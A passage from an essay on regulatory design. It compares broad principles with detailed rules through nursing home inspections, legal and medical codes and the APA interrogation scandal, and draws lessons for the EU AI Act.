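Even on the homelike environment, the Australian inspectors and the nurse independently gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

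The table exaggerates the difference, because the American figures count only faults, while the Australian score also counts agreement that a home has done well. Two inspectors who each passed homes at random 90% of the time would agree in more than 80% of cases. The Braithwaites had a good answer to part of this problem. The homes in their study met only 18 of the 31 outcome standards on average, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. Raters giving passes at random at that rate would have agreed only about half the time.

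Some of the American teams also visited weeks apart, so conditions could have changed between visits. But homes would probably correct faults after the first visit, and in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more faults than the first. The Braithwaites acknowledged that their hypothesis "may simply not be true". The direction of the result is fairly convincing, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

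The explanation comes mainly from 103 inspections that the research team watched in the two countries. Because nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, American inspectors typically noticed that something was wrong, searched for a rule to cite, and marked the remaining rules as met without discussing them. Which rule they found, and how many they cited for the same fault, depended partly on luck and on their profession. Australian teams could discuss the evidence on each of the 31 points, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. Almost all of Australia's directors of nursing had also taken a course on the outcome standards, so managers and inspectors understood them in the same way.

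The Australian inspectors also relied heavily on what residents told them. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can usually agree on whether the residents like it. American homes could prepare more easily for inspection because they knew what inspectors would count. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. One administrator said, "You can fool most inspectors on most standards with paper compliance."

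Inspectors can agree on a rating and still be wrong. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicine and often found error rates of 10% or more, while the initial Australian visits missed such errors. The study also tested agreement only within each state, and the Braithwaites suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would agree less. They thought Australia should adopt some of the American checks.

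Australia replaced this inspection system in the late 1990s. In 2019 inspectors found that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by the company Bupa failed health and safety standards (Sheehy, 2019, *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*). This is a reason not to assume that broad requirements keep working once the people and routines that supported them are gone, though it does not refute the earlier study, because the system had changed.

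### Writing the ideal beside the duty

Professional bodies have tried to protect aspirational content by keeping it separate from the enforceable rules within the same code. The American Bar Association's 1969 model code for lawyers had "Disciplinary Rules", which set a minimum, and "Ethical Considerations", which described what lawyers should strive for. This division closely resembles Fuller's distinction between duty and aspiration. One Ethical Consideration called on every lawyer to find time to help disadvantaged people, but a lawyer who never did so broke no Disciplinary Rule.

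Lawyers could not always tell which part of the code bound them, because courts sometimes cited the aspirational passages when they ruled on a lawyer's conduct. In 1983 the association replaced the code with a set of rules followed by explanatory comments. This made the duties clearer and removed most of the separate ideals, but the new rule on free legal work still said only that lawyers "should" do it. Ten years later the association added a target of at least 50 hours a year, which gave lawyers a definite goal but may also have encouraged them to stop once they reached it.

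The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, uses "must" and "should" for different kinds of duty in *Good medical practice*. Doctors have to meet a "must" duty unless they can justify not doing so. A "should" duty may not apply in every situation, or a doctor may be unable to meet it for reasons beyond their control. A doctor therefore needs a reason to ignore a "should", whereas a company can ignore one in a European technical standard and still conform to the standard. The medical guidance seems a better model for AI rules than the lawyers' code of 1969, because it allows for exceptions without making the provision optional.

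### The psychologists' code and the interrogations

The American Psychological Association (APA) also has a two-part code. Its first aspirational principle is that psychologists "take care to do no harm", and its enforceable provisions require them to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people they work with. The code did not keep psychologists away from abusive interrogations, so writing the ideal beside the duty was not enough to preserve it.

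After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA and the US military authorised harsh methods for questioning prisoners, including sleep deprivation and painful "stress positions". Psychologists advised on some of these interrogations. In June 2005 an APA task force, most of whose members worked for the Department of Defense, met for three days and concluded that psychologists could ethically take part, within limits. The APA's board adopted the task force's report less than a week later.

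In 2014 the APA hired a law firm to investigate. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) reviewed more than 50,000 documents for *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*. They found that the APA's ethics director and other officials had colluded with defence officials to keep the guidelines from restricting interrogators more than the military's own policies did. The APA officials' main motive was to win favour with the Department of Defense, a large employer of psychologists. The investigators found no evidence that APA officials knew of the harsh interrogation programme, but concluded that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out.

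The guidelines did prohibit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But government lawyers had already defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or another serious injury. Michael Wessells, one of the few task force members from outside the military, wanted the task force to use the definitions in international law and decide whether particular methods, such as sleep deprivation, were acceptable. The majority refused. The ethics director promised a casebook of examples within four to six months, but the APA dropped the plan. The task force's report quoted the sentence in the code's principles about safeguarding people's "welfare and rights" but left out the one before it, about doing no harm.

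The enforceable part of the code also contained an exception. Since 2002, psychologists who could not resolve a conflict between the code and the law had been free to follow the law, which the APA took to include military orders. Critics called this a "Nuremberg defense". Hoffman and colleagues found that the drafters had proposed the exception in October 2000, almost a year before the September 11 attacks, mainly to help psychologists who received court orders for patients' records. It was a sensible exception for that purpose, but the drafters overlooked what else it would permit.

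When people complained about individual psychologists, the APA's Ethics Office could contact witnesses and request documents from them, but its long-standing practice was to read only what the two sides sent in. It kept the complaints against John Leso, an Army psychologist accused of presiding over abusive interrogations at Guantanamo Bay, in "preliminary investigation" for about six years and then closed them. While the APA was publicly describing its rules as strict, an official recommending the closure wrote that sleep deprivation and withholding food might not be cruel in themselves, depending on the circumstances.

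Some of those involved dispute the investigation. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page links to a response by Morgan Banks, the Army psychologist who worked most closely with the ethics director. Banks asked whether the investigation was too much like a prosecutor's argument to a grand jury. Hoffman and colleagues could not compel anyone to talk and could not see classified files, and they issued a revised version of their report in September 2015. Their account of people's motives is therefore open to challenge. The omitted sentence and the refusal to rule on sleep deprivation are easier to verify, since anyone can read the task force's report.

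The official wording of the APA's principle did not change, but its interpreters wanted a particular answer, and the prisoners were in no position to object. A broad duty of fairness had helped the FSA act against sales that no detailed rule prohibited, but the APA used equally broad wording to avoid deciding whether psychologists could help keep a prisoner awake. A short list of forbidden methods would have protected prisoners better, because the ethics director would have had to argue openly for removing an item.

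Psychiatric News reports that the APA has since changed its code to say that nobody may use any part of it to justify violating human rights. In August 2015 its governing council also voted to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations. Both changes set firm limits where there had been room for judgement.

### Features that AI rules could use

Broad wording kept its force where someone outside the regulated organisation could interpret it according to its purpose and had evidence from the people it was meant to protect. The CJEU had CK's contradictory score, the FSA had the complaints that reached the ombudsman, and the Australian inspectors could talk to residents. The APA had neither an independent interpreter nor the prisoners' accounts. Drafters of AI rules can make these conditions more likely, but some of the features available to them help more than others.

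The easiest way to keep a principle's meaning in an enforceable rule is to state the rule's purpose in the binding text. Article 14 of the AI Act does this for human oversight, which must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An authority could use that aim to ask the food delivery platform which risks an employee can prevent in twelve seconds. However, a stated purpose only helps if somebody applies it. The psychologists' code also stated its purpose, but the task force quoted a different sentence.

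Outcome tests would probably achieve more, but AI makes them harder. A nursing home inspector can walk into the dining room to find out whether residents like the food, whereas rejected job applicants are scattered across a country and may not know that software rejected them. The law would have to require companies to keep a way of contacting these people and to let the authority use it. An inspector could then ask a sample of students whom software had flagged for cheating whether anyone at their college had listened to them before accusing them. It would be better not to turn the answers into a pass mark, because the company would start working towards the mark, as some American nursing homes did.

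Regular revision can keep a rule close to its purpose if it draws on complaints. In July 2008 the ombudsman's chairman wrote to the FSA that the insurance complaints pointed to a problem far too large to solve case by case, and the new measures followed two years later. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. But legislators can also use a revision to weaken a duty before anyone has tested it, as they did with AI literacy. They could reduce that danger by requiring reviewers to publish evidence of how the existing duty has worked. The APA's missing casebook suggests also letting provisional guidance expire if the promised examples do not appear on time.

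A right to sue lets people bring cases that an authority might never choose, such as the one over a €10 phone contract, which a regulator looking for an important test case would have passed over. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority and gives some of them a right to an explanation, but it contains no general right to compensation. Adding one would help people whom an authority ignores, though drafters might respond by narrowing the duty, as the FSA did with "reasonable steps". An ombudsman for AI decisions could be a good compromise. British bank customers could not sue over the Principles, but at the time of the 2011 case the ombudsman could order a bank to pay up to £100,000.

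The most valuable feature is a regulator that can act even when a company's paperwork is correct, and the AI Act provides for one. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to deal with the risk. This is close to the position Ouseley upheld for the banks, in that following the detailed requirements is not necessarily enough. The company that sells exam software could still have to stop its product from flagging students with nystagmus for cheating, even if it had a complete risk register, a certificate and a documented choice of fairness measure.

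Companies will raise the same objection as the banks, and it will be stronger if they have followed a harmonised standard that the Commission itself approved. Authorities could partly answer it by publishing their reasons and giving companies time to make changes before penalising them. They also have to be willing to use the power. The APA's Ethics Office was allowed to contact witnesses and did not, and New York's officials missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors found in the same companies. Authorities could publish how many investigations went beyond the provider's own documents, which would show companies whether they can rely on the file alone.
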